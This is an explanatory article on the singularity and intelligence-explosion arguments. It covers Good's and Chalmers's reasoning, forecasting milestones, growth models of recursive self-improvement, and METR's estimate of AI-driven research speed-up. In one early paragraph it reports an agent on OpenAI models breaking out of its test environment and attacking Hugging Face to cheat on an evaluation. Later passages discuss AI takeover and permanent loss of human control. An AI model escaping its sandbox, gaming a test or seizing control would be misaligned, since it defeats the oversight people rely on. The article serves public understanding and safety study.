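# Could AI surpass human intelligence within months, and what would "game over" mean for human control?

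## What is being claimed: superintelligence, the Singularity and three different clocks

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) becomes more intelligent than people and starts to change the world faster than they can follow. In the usual account, AI systems become able to do the work of the people who build AI, and they build better systems, which in turn build even better ones. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and a period in which it sharply accelerates progress is called an intelligence explosion. Some researchers go further and claim that such an explosion would carry AI past human intelligence within months, and that people would then permanently lose control. "Game over" refers to this permanent loss of control.

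On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that "the SF crowd is right that we are on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the remark and Altman's call for limits on AI self-improvement. But in July he had already said on a different podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026).

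The word "singularity" probably changed its meaning between July, when the event was said to be under way, and December, when it was said to be still ahead. ABC7's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the July singularity as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Stanciuc explained the December one as the point where AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it, and Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, calls it a turning point past which AI "transcends human control and comprehension". These are different events, because an AI system that helps to write its successor has crossed the July threshold, but its makers may still understand and control everything it does. Sanders adds that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date.

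Days before Altman's July remark, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity, because the models were still trying to finish a task people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. In his view, the singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The older definitions are more exact than any of these.

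### Good's last invention

The argument goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who broke codes at Bletchley Park. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

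Good added that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many quotations of the passage leave out. Much of the present dispute is about that condition. Without docility, Good's reasoning still leads to superintelligence, but the machine would be humanity's last invention because people had lost control of it, rather than because they needed no others. Good favoured building it because he thought humanity's survival depended on it, and he thought someone would probably succeed before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his reasoning about machine design doesn't depend on when the machine is built, or on the route he favoured, which relied on a theory of how the brain stores meaning.

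### What would make a Singularity true

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

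Vinge had a strict definition of the Singularity. In the 1950s John von Neumann had spoken of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant only very fast ordinary progress. For Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it the world would get merely "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". This standard can be applied to Altman's December forecasts of nanobots, space elevators and an end to the common cold. Even if all of them arrived in one year, Vinge would not have called it the Singularity unless minds greater than human ones were driving the progress.

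Vinge argues by analogy with evolution that the kind of mind matters more than the number of inventions. Animals adapt roughly as fast as natural selection works, while people can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Superhuman minds would be another step of that size, and a person could forecast what follows no better than an animal could forecast human history. He therefore describes the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded". He had no model to support this, and wrote that he had only analogies to offer about what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event.

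In his paper, he distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like ours running much faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that is better in kind. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Only two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence involve machines or networks that "wake up". In the other two, people become superhuman themselves, through close links with computers or through biology. That sort of Singularity would in a sense end the human era, but it is hard to call it a loss of control to AI.

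Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the term, built his version around something like these last routes. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he predicted human-level AI around 2029, continued acceleration after that, and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. In both his version and Vinge's, machine intelligence overtakes humanity and progress becomes impossible to predict, but Kurzweil emphasizes the long acceleration of technology in general, while Vinge emphasizes the arrival of a greater mind. Because Kurzweil's timetable puts about sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity, and ends with people merging with machines, someone could accept all of it and still reject both "within months" and "game over".

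### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument into a form that people can check line by line. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets aside a loose sense of the word (fast change with unpredictable results) and a very strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity), and keeps what he takes to be the core: an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism. He then defines three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In slightly plainer words than his, the argument goes:

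1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean something that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems: a disaster, a lack of desire to do it, or active prevention. Without this restriction, anything that prevents superintelligence would count as a defeater, and the conclusion would be trivially true. A worldwide ban on AI research is a defeater, so it would prevent superintelligence without refuting the argument. But if AI+ could not find the next improvement, premise 3 would be false. Chalmers concedes that the distinction is blurry, and gives limited resources as an example that could count as either.

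The intelligence explosion depends on Premise 3, which rests on Good's argument that a machine better than people at designing machines can design one better than itself, and so can its successor. This requires that intelligence can be compared between systems, which Chalmers assumes for simplicity. It doesn't require the systems to be conscious, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. It also doesn't require them to get faster. Chalmers treats a "speed explosion" as a separate idea, in which processing speed doubles after every two years of work as the designers experience it. If the designers are themselves programs running on those processors, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years. Physical limits rule out infinitely many doublings, but perhaps not a long run of the early ones.

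The argument does not establish a date. Chalmers stipulated "within centuries" for "before long" and "within decades" for "soon after". He thought "within years" was also a reasonable reading of "soon after", and noted that some would say days for the last step. In 2010, he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The premises do little to settle whether the passage from AI+ to AI++ takes a month or thirty years, because that depends on facts about research that a philosophical argument can't supply. The conclusion also does not address control, and is compatible with the docile AI++ that Good hoped for.

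In a commentary for the think tank IEET, a listener at a talk Chalmers gave on the argument complained that Chalmers refused to say what AI, AI+ and AI++ meant. The published paper defines them, as above. But the complaint applies in part to the wider debate, where people use "smarter than humans" for several different achievements.

### More intelligent than humans at what?

AI has already surpassed very able people in some narrow senses. The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot, says in *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (2026) that one OpenAI model often writes a better small block of code than he would, and that a Google model beats him at writing kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Levent Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's AI system, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, and the mathematician Kit Yates then wrote in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*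 (2026) that AI had overtaken humans in arguably their most difficult mental endeavour. These are large achievements, but neither involves being better than people at everything.

Forecasters have tried to define the wider milestones. The most detailed definitions come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The table combines definitions from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) with newer wording for two of them from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Artificial general intelligence is an older, looser term that forecasters define differently.

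| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Roughly the full range of human cognitive work, at about human level |
| Automated coder | All the coding at an AI company, in place of its entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | AI research so good that a company would rather keep the AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI |
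| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually every cognitive task better than top human experts, and so all white-collar work |
| Superintelligence | Virtually every cognitive task better than the best humans, by twice the margin that separates the best humans from the median professional |

The argument depends on the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which differs from the other kinds of AI because it surpasses humans only at AI research. It might be mediocre at law, biology or persuasion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says that once such a system exists, people can use it to build better AI and so "quickly end up with" a TED-AI or superintelligence. That may be right, but "quickly" is a prediction about how much more and better researchers would speed up research, and a person can accept that the SAR is near without accepting that prediction.

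Even "superintelligence" has no agreed threshold. The AI Futures Project sets it at twice the gap between the best and the median professional, and Chalmers at the gap between a genius and a mouse. A system could far exceed the first threshold and still be nowhere near the second, so forecasts of "superintelligence by" some year can't be compared without knowing which threshold each forecaster used. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?* that without consistent definitions of AGI or the Singularity, researchers can hardly study either empirically. The table partly answers this objection, since a company could in principle find out whether it would rather keep its AI or its staff. Measuring twice the gap between the best and the median at "virtually all" tasks would be much harder.

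### Three clocks

Mowshowitz lists six events that people may mean when they talk about AI timelines, from a system with particular capabilities, through AI taking over AI research, to the death of everyone. Three clocks are enough for the claim about months, and they can run independently.

**Time until the fast phase starts.** This clock runs until recursive self-improvement has begun in earnest, with people less and less involved and each advance bringing the next one sooner. As Mowshowitz says, there will be no exact minute when it begins, but the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher is a reasonable marker. Lifland and colleagues now think that arrival is likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. On this clock, "within months" means that the fast phase will start within months from now, so a couple of uneventful years would refute the claim.

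**How long the fast phase lasts.** This is the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Here "within months" is a claim about how research works, and it could be true of an explosion that starts in 2045. Opinions vary widely. In the AI Futures Project's own simulations, the passage from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes the explosion stalls until more computing power is available. The survey group AI Impacts used a looser standard in 2023, when it asked machine-learning researchers how likely it was that a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster over less than five years. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that 53% of them gave this at least an even chance. Because the question allowed for almost five years, that figure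 doesn't support an explosion lasting months.

**Time until the point of no return.** Mowshowitz defines this as the time when, for practical purposes, human decisions can no longer change how things play out. It could pass unnoticed, well before any visible takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse ties it to the start of the explosion, when humanity, if it loses control, can never regain it. But an explosion that produced docile machines would have no such point, and people could also hand over control slowly, without any explosion, to systems that surpass them one skill at a time. On this clock, "within months" is a claim about power as well as capability. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, a researcher who was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, makes such a claim, saying that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

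Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance that someone develops superintelligence in 2027, but calls it realistic but unlikely that humanity passes the point of no return that year. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, which is soon but not "within months". Someone else could believe that the fast phase is ten years away but will last only a few months. Reporters would call all three believers in the singularity, though the three might disagree completely about what to do next year.

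### The argument in five steps

Chalmers's premises only go as far as superintelligence, so the claim people make in 2026 needs more premises. That claim has five steps. The first determines when the fast phase starts, the next two how long it lasts, and the last two whether there is a point of no return. Someone could reasonably doubt any step while accepting all the earlier ones.

1. **AI automates AI research.** AI systems come to do the work of the best human researchers, including the choice of what to try next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, took the Riemann proof as a sign that this is close. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he argued that the methods behind it should carry over to anything one can definitely test, and that this includes making AI "better at making AI". How much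 of AI research one can definitely test is a question that his remark leaves open.

2. **Progress accelerates.** The automated researchers make AI better faster than people did, and the improved systems speed things up again. A single jump in pace isn't enough; the gains have to keep feeding back.

3. **Nothing stops it early.** The acceleration continues until AI is far beyond human ability, without running short of computing power or good ideas, without waiting on slow experiments, and without anybody calling a halt.

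4. **People can no longer judge the systems.** The work becomes too fast or too difficult for people to tell whether it is sound, or whether the systems want what their developers intended. Altman made the connection in December, in words that Sanders quotes: "Things that we can't understand may also be harder for us to control."

5. **People lose control, and can't get it back.** Good's condition fails. The systems are not docile, they can act on aims of their own against human opposition, and no later human decision changes the outcome.

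## How AI research could speed itself up: the feedback loop and its arithmetic

AI companies improve their models by repeating much the same steps. A researcher has an idea, such as a better way to filter the training data or a change to the network's design. Someone writes the code and tests it, mostly in small training runs that show whether the change helps. The changes that work go into a full training run, which can take months and produces a new model.

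The loop closes when the new model does some of this work in the next round. It may pick better ideas than the old model and make fewer coding mistakes. If it also needs less computing power, the company can run more copies on the chips it already has, or run each copy faster. So one improvement can increase both the quality and the number of automated researchers looking for the next one. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analyze this loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They expect that soon after AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

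Parts of the loop are at least a decade old. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists a 2016 project that used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, and a 2022 project that used it to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of those networks' computing time. Today's systems also write code for their successors and run experiments. People define recursive self-improvement differently, which is the main reason they disagree about whether it has begun. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to better AI, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people.

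Two METR researchers and seven other economists therefore avoid the term when they need to be exact. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), they ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that keeps getting faster even if the company never hires another person or buys another chip. A loop can exist for years, and be very useful, without being strong enough to sustain acceleration in this way.

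### Why months would have to mean software

AI can improve AI through software, chip design or chip production. Software here means algorithms, training methods, data, and scaffolds, which are the programs around a model that let it use tools and work through long tasks. Once a software improvement works, a company can copy it to all its computers. A better chip design doesn't help until a factory makes the chips and someone installs them. Better chip production usually also requires new machines and factories.

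In Ord's examples, one cycle of the loop can take seconds if an AI redesigns its own scaffold, months if it designs better pretraining (the long first stage of training), and decades if it designs a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips.

Money creates another feedback loop, because better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips. This loop is already strong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. But it is slower than the software loop, and over a few months a company mostly has to work with the chips it has or has already ordered. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a year might be long enough for automated chip research and production to make a substantial difference. In an explosion that lasts months, nearly all the gains would have to come from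 better software. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion and concludes that it could produce far more advanced systems within months without any added computing power.

### From Bostrom's ratio to a growth model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question into a single ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

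Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort, human or machine, going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system supplies most of the effort, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. The doublings speed up if recalcitrance falls and slow down if it rises. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, and slow if it took decades or centuries. A takeoff that lasts months falls into his moderate category.

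Bostrom's ratio is hard to test because neither intelligence nor recalcitrance has a unit. More recent models replace intelligence with software efficiency, which does have one: the amount of computing power a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Let A be software efficiency, so that when A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. Let C be all the research effort that anyone has spent on AI software so far, and suppose that

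A = C^r

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total effort doubles once. Doubling all the effort ever spent makes the software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 41% more efficient if r is 0.5. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so the effort spent each month is proportional to A.

To double A, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling starts from a C that is already 2^(1/r) times as large, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort. But A has doubled, so the effort also comes in twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

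2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, efficiency still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the last and the explosion fades. The table works this through for a first doubling that takes two months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months taken by doublings 1 to 5 | Total months |
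|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.0, 1.4, 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 | 5.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.3 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 2.0, 2.7, 3.6, 4.9, 6.6 | 20 |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. If human researchers triple efficiency every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, they would need a little over three years to achieve that.

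The two-month first doubling is also an assumption, and it matters as much as r does. At a tripling per year, one doubling takes about seven and a half months, so a first doubling of two months means that full automation has already made research almost four times as fast. If automation made research ten times as fast instead, five doublings would take about seven and a half months even with r at 0.7, where each doubling takes longer than the last. If automation brought no initial jump, five doublings would take 21 months even with r at 2. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but whether the fast phase lasts months also depends on the initial speedup.

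The basic model also ignores duplicated work. A thousand automated researchers who start on the same day will often try the same things, so twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. Economists account for this with another exponent, λ, between 0 and 1, which changes the factor in the table to 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). The threshold stays at r = 1, but the factor moves closer to 1, which brings growth closer to steady. With r at 2 and λ at 0.5, five doublings take 7.3 months instead of 5.6.

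### Why nobody should expect infinity

If r is above 1, the doublings in this model shorten so regularly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, which is less than seven months at r = 2 and about eighteen months at r = 1.2. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Modellers expect the equation to stop matching reality before that point, and argue only that it may fit well for a while. Similarly, no population of bacteria grows forever, but exponential growth is a good model of a young one.

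The equation probably fails first on timing, because it assumes an improvement helps as soon as someone finds it, when in reality the improvement has to go around the feedback loop first. At r = 2, the tenth doubling would take less than three days, which could hardly be possible if it needed a new training run.

Ord calls the time it takes to go once round the loop the generation time, and he proves that whether capability can become infinite by a finite date depends almost entirely on it. If the generation time has any minimum, however short, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Capability is then still finite on that date, however large the finite amount each round adds. To reach infinity, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough, for example by halving every round. The speed explosion that Chalmers described has this form.

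Doublings could still get faster for many rounds without growth ever heading for infinity, and Ord thinks this is the more likely kind of explosive growth. In his sketch, growth starts as a slow exponential, and its rate climbs as AI takes over more of the work and shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth continues as a fast exponential, at a very high but steady rate. It later flattens out as the system nears a ceiling, which might be set by the laws of physics or just by the limits of this type of neural network.

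Forethought notes that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so each generation of AI might train its successor faster than people trained it. Ord accepts this but expects training time to stop falling at some point. He suggests that regulators could require companies to report their generation times, which outsiders currently can't measure.

In this model, a rise in A means more AI work from the same chips, so even infinite efficiency would not mean infinite intelligence. Ord says the model describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as a kind of lower bound, because the automated researchers could also work on making themselves smarter. But on some measures, a rise to infinity would mean very little. One popular measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured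 by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would only show that the model could do the kinds of tasks in that test with perfect reliability. It might still be bad at learning from a few examples.

### Estimating r

When effort and efficiency have both grown steadily, researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency to have tripled every year. Staff at the leading companies and the computing power available for experiments have also roughly tripled every year, so their r is 1. That is exactly on the threshold, so a small error in either growth rate can change whether growth in the model explodes.

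Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used computer chess to make one of the earlier estimates, which was below 1, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Eth and Davidson looked at several areas of software, found a range from 1 to 4, and concluded that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then settled on a central value of 1.2 in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind these estimates are weaker than most people realise. The table below lists their own estimates with the others, as collected by Tadepalli in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The last column applies the basic model to each central estimate, again assuming that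 the first doubling takes two months.

| Source | Evidence | r | Range | Months for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 14 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 8 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 8 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 9 |

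The central estimates differ on whether there would be an explosion at all, but the times they give for five doublings differ only by a factor of about two. The ranges are much wider. At one end of Davidson and Houlden's range, five doublings take less than five months, and at the other end they take more than sixteen years.

Estimates of both growth rates behind r are weak. Nobody observes software efficiency directly. Researchers usually estimate how much of the improvement in AI came from more computing power and credit the rest to better software. This requires knowing how much computing power went into each model, and those figures have been uncertain since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of threefold a year for pretraining and of 3.5-fold and tenfold for all software progress. In December 2025, Anson Ho and other researchers put it at about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone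 for AI Benchmarks*. If research effort triples every year, a threefold gain in efficiency gives an r of 1, a sixfold gain gives 1.6 and a tenfold gain gives 2.1. These estimates don't all measure quite the same thing, but the choice between them matters far more than any refinement of the model.

Research effort is no easier to measure. Most estimates rely on the number of employees, which includes people who do no research and counts average and exceptional engineers equally. They also leave out the help that AI systems already provide. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster than the number of staff, r is lower than estimated. All the evidence also comes from research led by people, so it may not apply to research done by machines. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies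 to randomly give some teams extra staff and others extra computing power and see what happens, though they admit that this would be expensive. Asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers would cost much less, but would probably produce much worse evidence.

Yudkowsky argued for rising returns in 2013, before any of these estimates existed, using evidence from human evolution. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but people can do science and chimpanzees can't. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it rose, the later steps towards modern humans should have taken far longer than the earlier ones, but the fossil record shows no such slowdown. Evolution kept up a steady pace even though better brains didn't make it any better at designing them. Yudkowsky reasoned that a designer that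 did improve along with its designs should accelerate.

The brain example is good evidence against a limit on intelligence just above the chimpanzee level. It is much weaker evidence about what lies above the human level, where there is no fossil record. The example is also subject to a selection effect, which Yudkowsky himself discussed, because only a species whose evolution went well can observe how smoothly it went. The argument also doesn't include a value for r, so we can't use it to tell whether an explosion would last months or decades.

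### When people still do part of the work

The basic model begins on the day when AI does all the research. To describe the time before that, Cunningham and colleagues split the loop into factors and multiply them. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, acceleration would sustain itself if each point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the current gain at about 9% per point, by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points its models had gained since early 2025.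 At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by roughly half, but it would have to double research effort for acceleration to sustain itself.

They think the fourfold gain is too high, so the true figure is probably lower than 9%. But they also think that each new point helps more than the last, and METR concludes that it can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The result also depends heavily on r. If r is above about 1.8 and everything else is unchanged, 9% per point would already be enough, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models is 1.89.

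An acceleration can also run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that initially divides its computing equally between two processes, only one of which AI can improve. Even if AI cuts that process's computing to almost nothing, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. They call this a growth spurt. For a while it would look like the start of an explosion, and people living through it might find it very hard to tell the difference.

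Tadepalli objects to a more basic assumption in these models, that quantity can replace quality. If all research effort is added into a single total, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he separates progress in capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from progress in efficiency (the amount of work that AI gets out of a chip on those tasks).

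An explosion requires AI both to take over more kinds of research work and to become more efficient. If AI does 90 of every 100 hours of research work instantly and people still do the other 10, research becomes at most ten times faster, however efficient the AI gets. For research to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over more of the remaining work. But if AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company spreads the same chips over more kinds of work and doesn't gain any more AI researchers.

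Tadepalli checked whether capability is rising fast enough by combining the growth in time horizons with the lengths of the tasks METR uses to test AI systems. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. That puts the returns on capability at 3.45, above the threshold of 1. Efficiency only just exceeds the threshold, at 1.07. When he varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations.

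He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. A more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Better data on efficiency would also help most, because an explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew most slowly, but happened 85% of the time in the fifth where it grew fastest. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it can show whether AI labour could replace human labour, but not whether there would be enough chips.

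### How many years fit into one

Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate both whether a software explosion would happen and how large it would be. They ran a model many times with different values for three uncertain quantities: how much faster research becomes when AI takes it over completely, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Their overall guess was a 60% chance that the explosion would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would squeeze in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, which includes gains from more computing power, but the explosion would have to match that rate with software alone.

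Three years of progress is a lot, roughly the difference between GPT-4, the best public model at the end of 2023, and the models of late 2026. Nobody knows how many years of ordinary progress lie between a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, reaching superintelligence within a year is more likely than not if the gap is three years, but unlikely if it is ten or more. They explicitly described all of this as speculative.

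### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project tries to cover the whole sequence from today's coding assistants to superintelligence in one model. The model has three stages, which use the same equations but depend on different skills.

In the first stage, which covers coding, the forecasters extend the trend in time horizons until it reaches the length they think an automated coder would need. They then adjust this straight-line projection. Investment, computing power and hiring may grow more slowly in future, which would delay the automated coder, while AI's own contribution to research may bring it forward. They also expect the trend to bend upwards at some point, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon. Since August, they have also used estimates of AI companies' revenue and of how much AI speeds up programmers to predict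 when the automated coder will arrive.

The second stage is about research taste, which here means skill at choosing what to work on, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A company with an automated coder can code experiments very quickly but only has enough chips to run a limited number, so it gains more from choosing better experiments than from coding them faster. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, and how long it lasts depends partly on how good AI's taste already is when coding is fully automated.

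The third stage is the explosion. In the fastest simulations, the AI's research taste improves so quickly that each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. It is another form of the condition r > 1. Each step needs more research effort because ideas get harder to find, and the AI's judgment has to improve fast enough to compensate. Davidson and Houlden focused on doing the same work with less computing power, but the AI Futures Project thinks better judgment about experiments would be the main driver. This is plausible, since chips for experiments would be scarce. There is even less data on how fast research taste improves than on how fast efficiency improves.

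With Lifland's December 2025 settings, 26% of the simulations went from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and 43% in less than three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mostly because the model leaves out automated chip-making and the rest of the economy. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo called the model the best existing one of an intelligence explosion, but said he trusted it less on how fast takeoff would be than on when it would begin.

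In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their forecasting model to explicitly simulate the training run of the leading AI system (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Previously, the model let software improvements take effect without waiting for a new system to be trained. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely in their forecasts.

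## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Models of the feedback loop need a starting value for how much AI is already speeding up AI research. Until recently, outsiders mostly had to rely on AI companies' own statements for that value. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on eleven weeks its staff spent at the company. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was the main reason.

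### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR investigated whether Anthropic's AI capabilities had started to grow faster, and how much of any change came from AI. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future one. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

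The main measure METR could discuss publicly was the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth. The overall judgment in the first row of the table also draws on evidence that METR could not publish.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, against March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
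| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

If Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times the old rate, they gained about as much in the past year as in the two years before it, while at 1.1 times the pace would barely have changed. The lowest result from the alternative analyses is well below the statistical interval, so the choice of method affects the estimate at least as much as statistical noise does.

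METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make comparisons with them misleading. The published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

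METR is confident that the faster improvement in models did not come from faster growth in training compute. It is much less sure about AI's role, but guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025.

Lifland and colleagues combined the two estimates to get an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times, and used it to bring their forecasts forward. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and about 2.4 at the high end. None of these figures accounts for error in the 80%, which METR called substantially uncertain.

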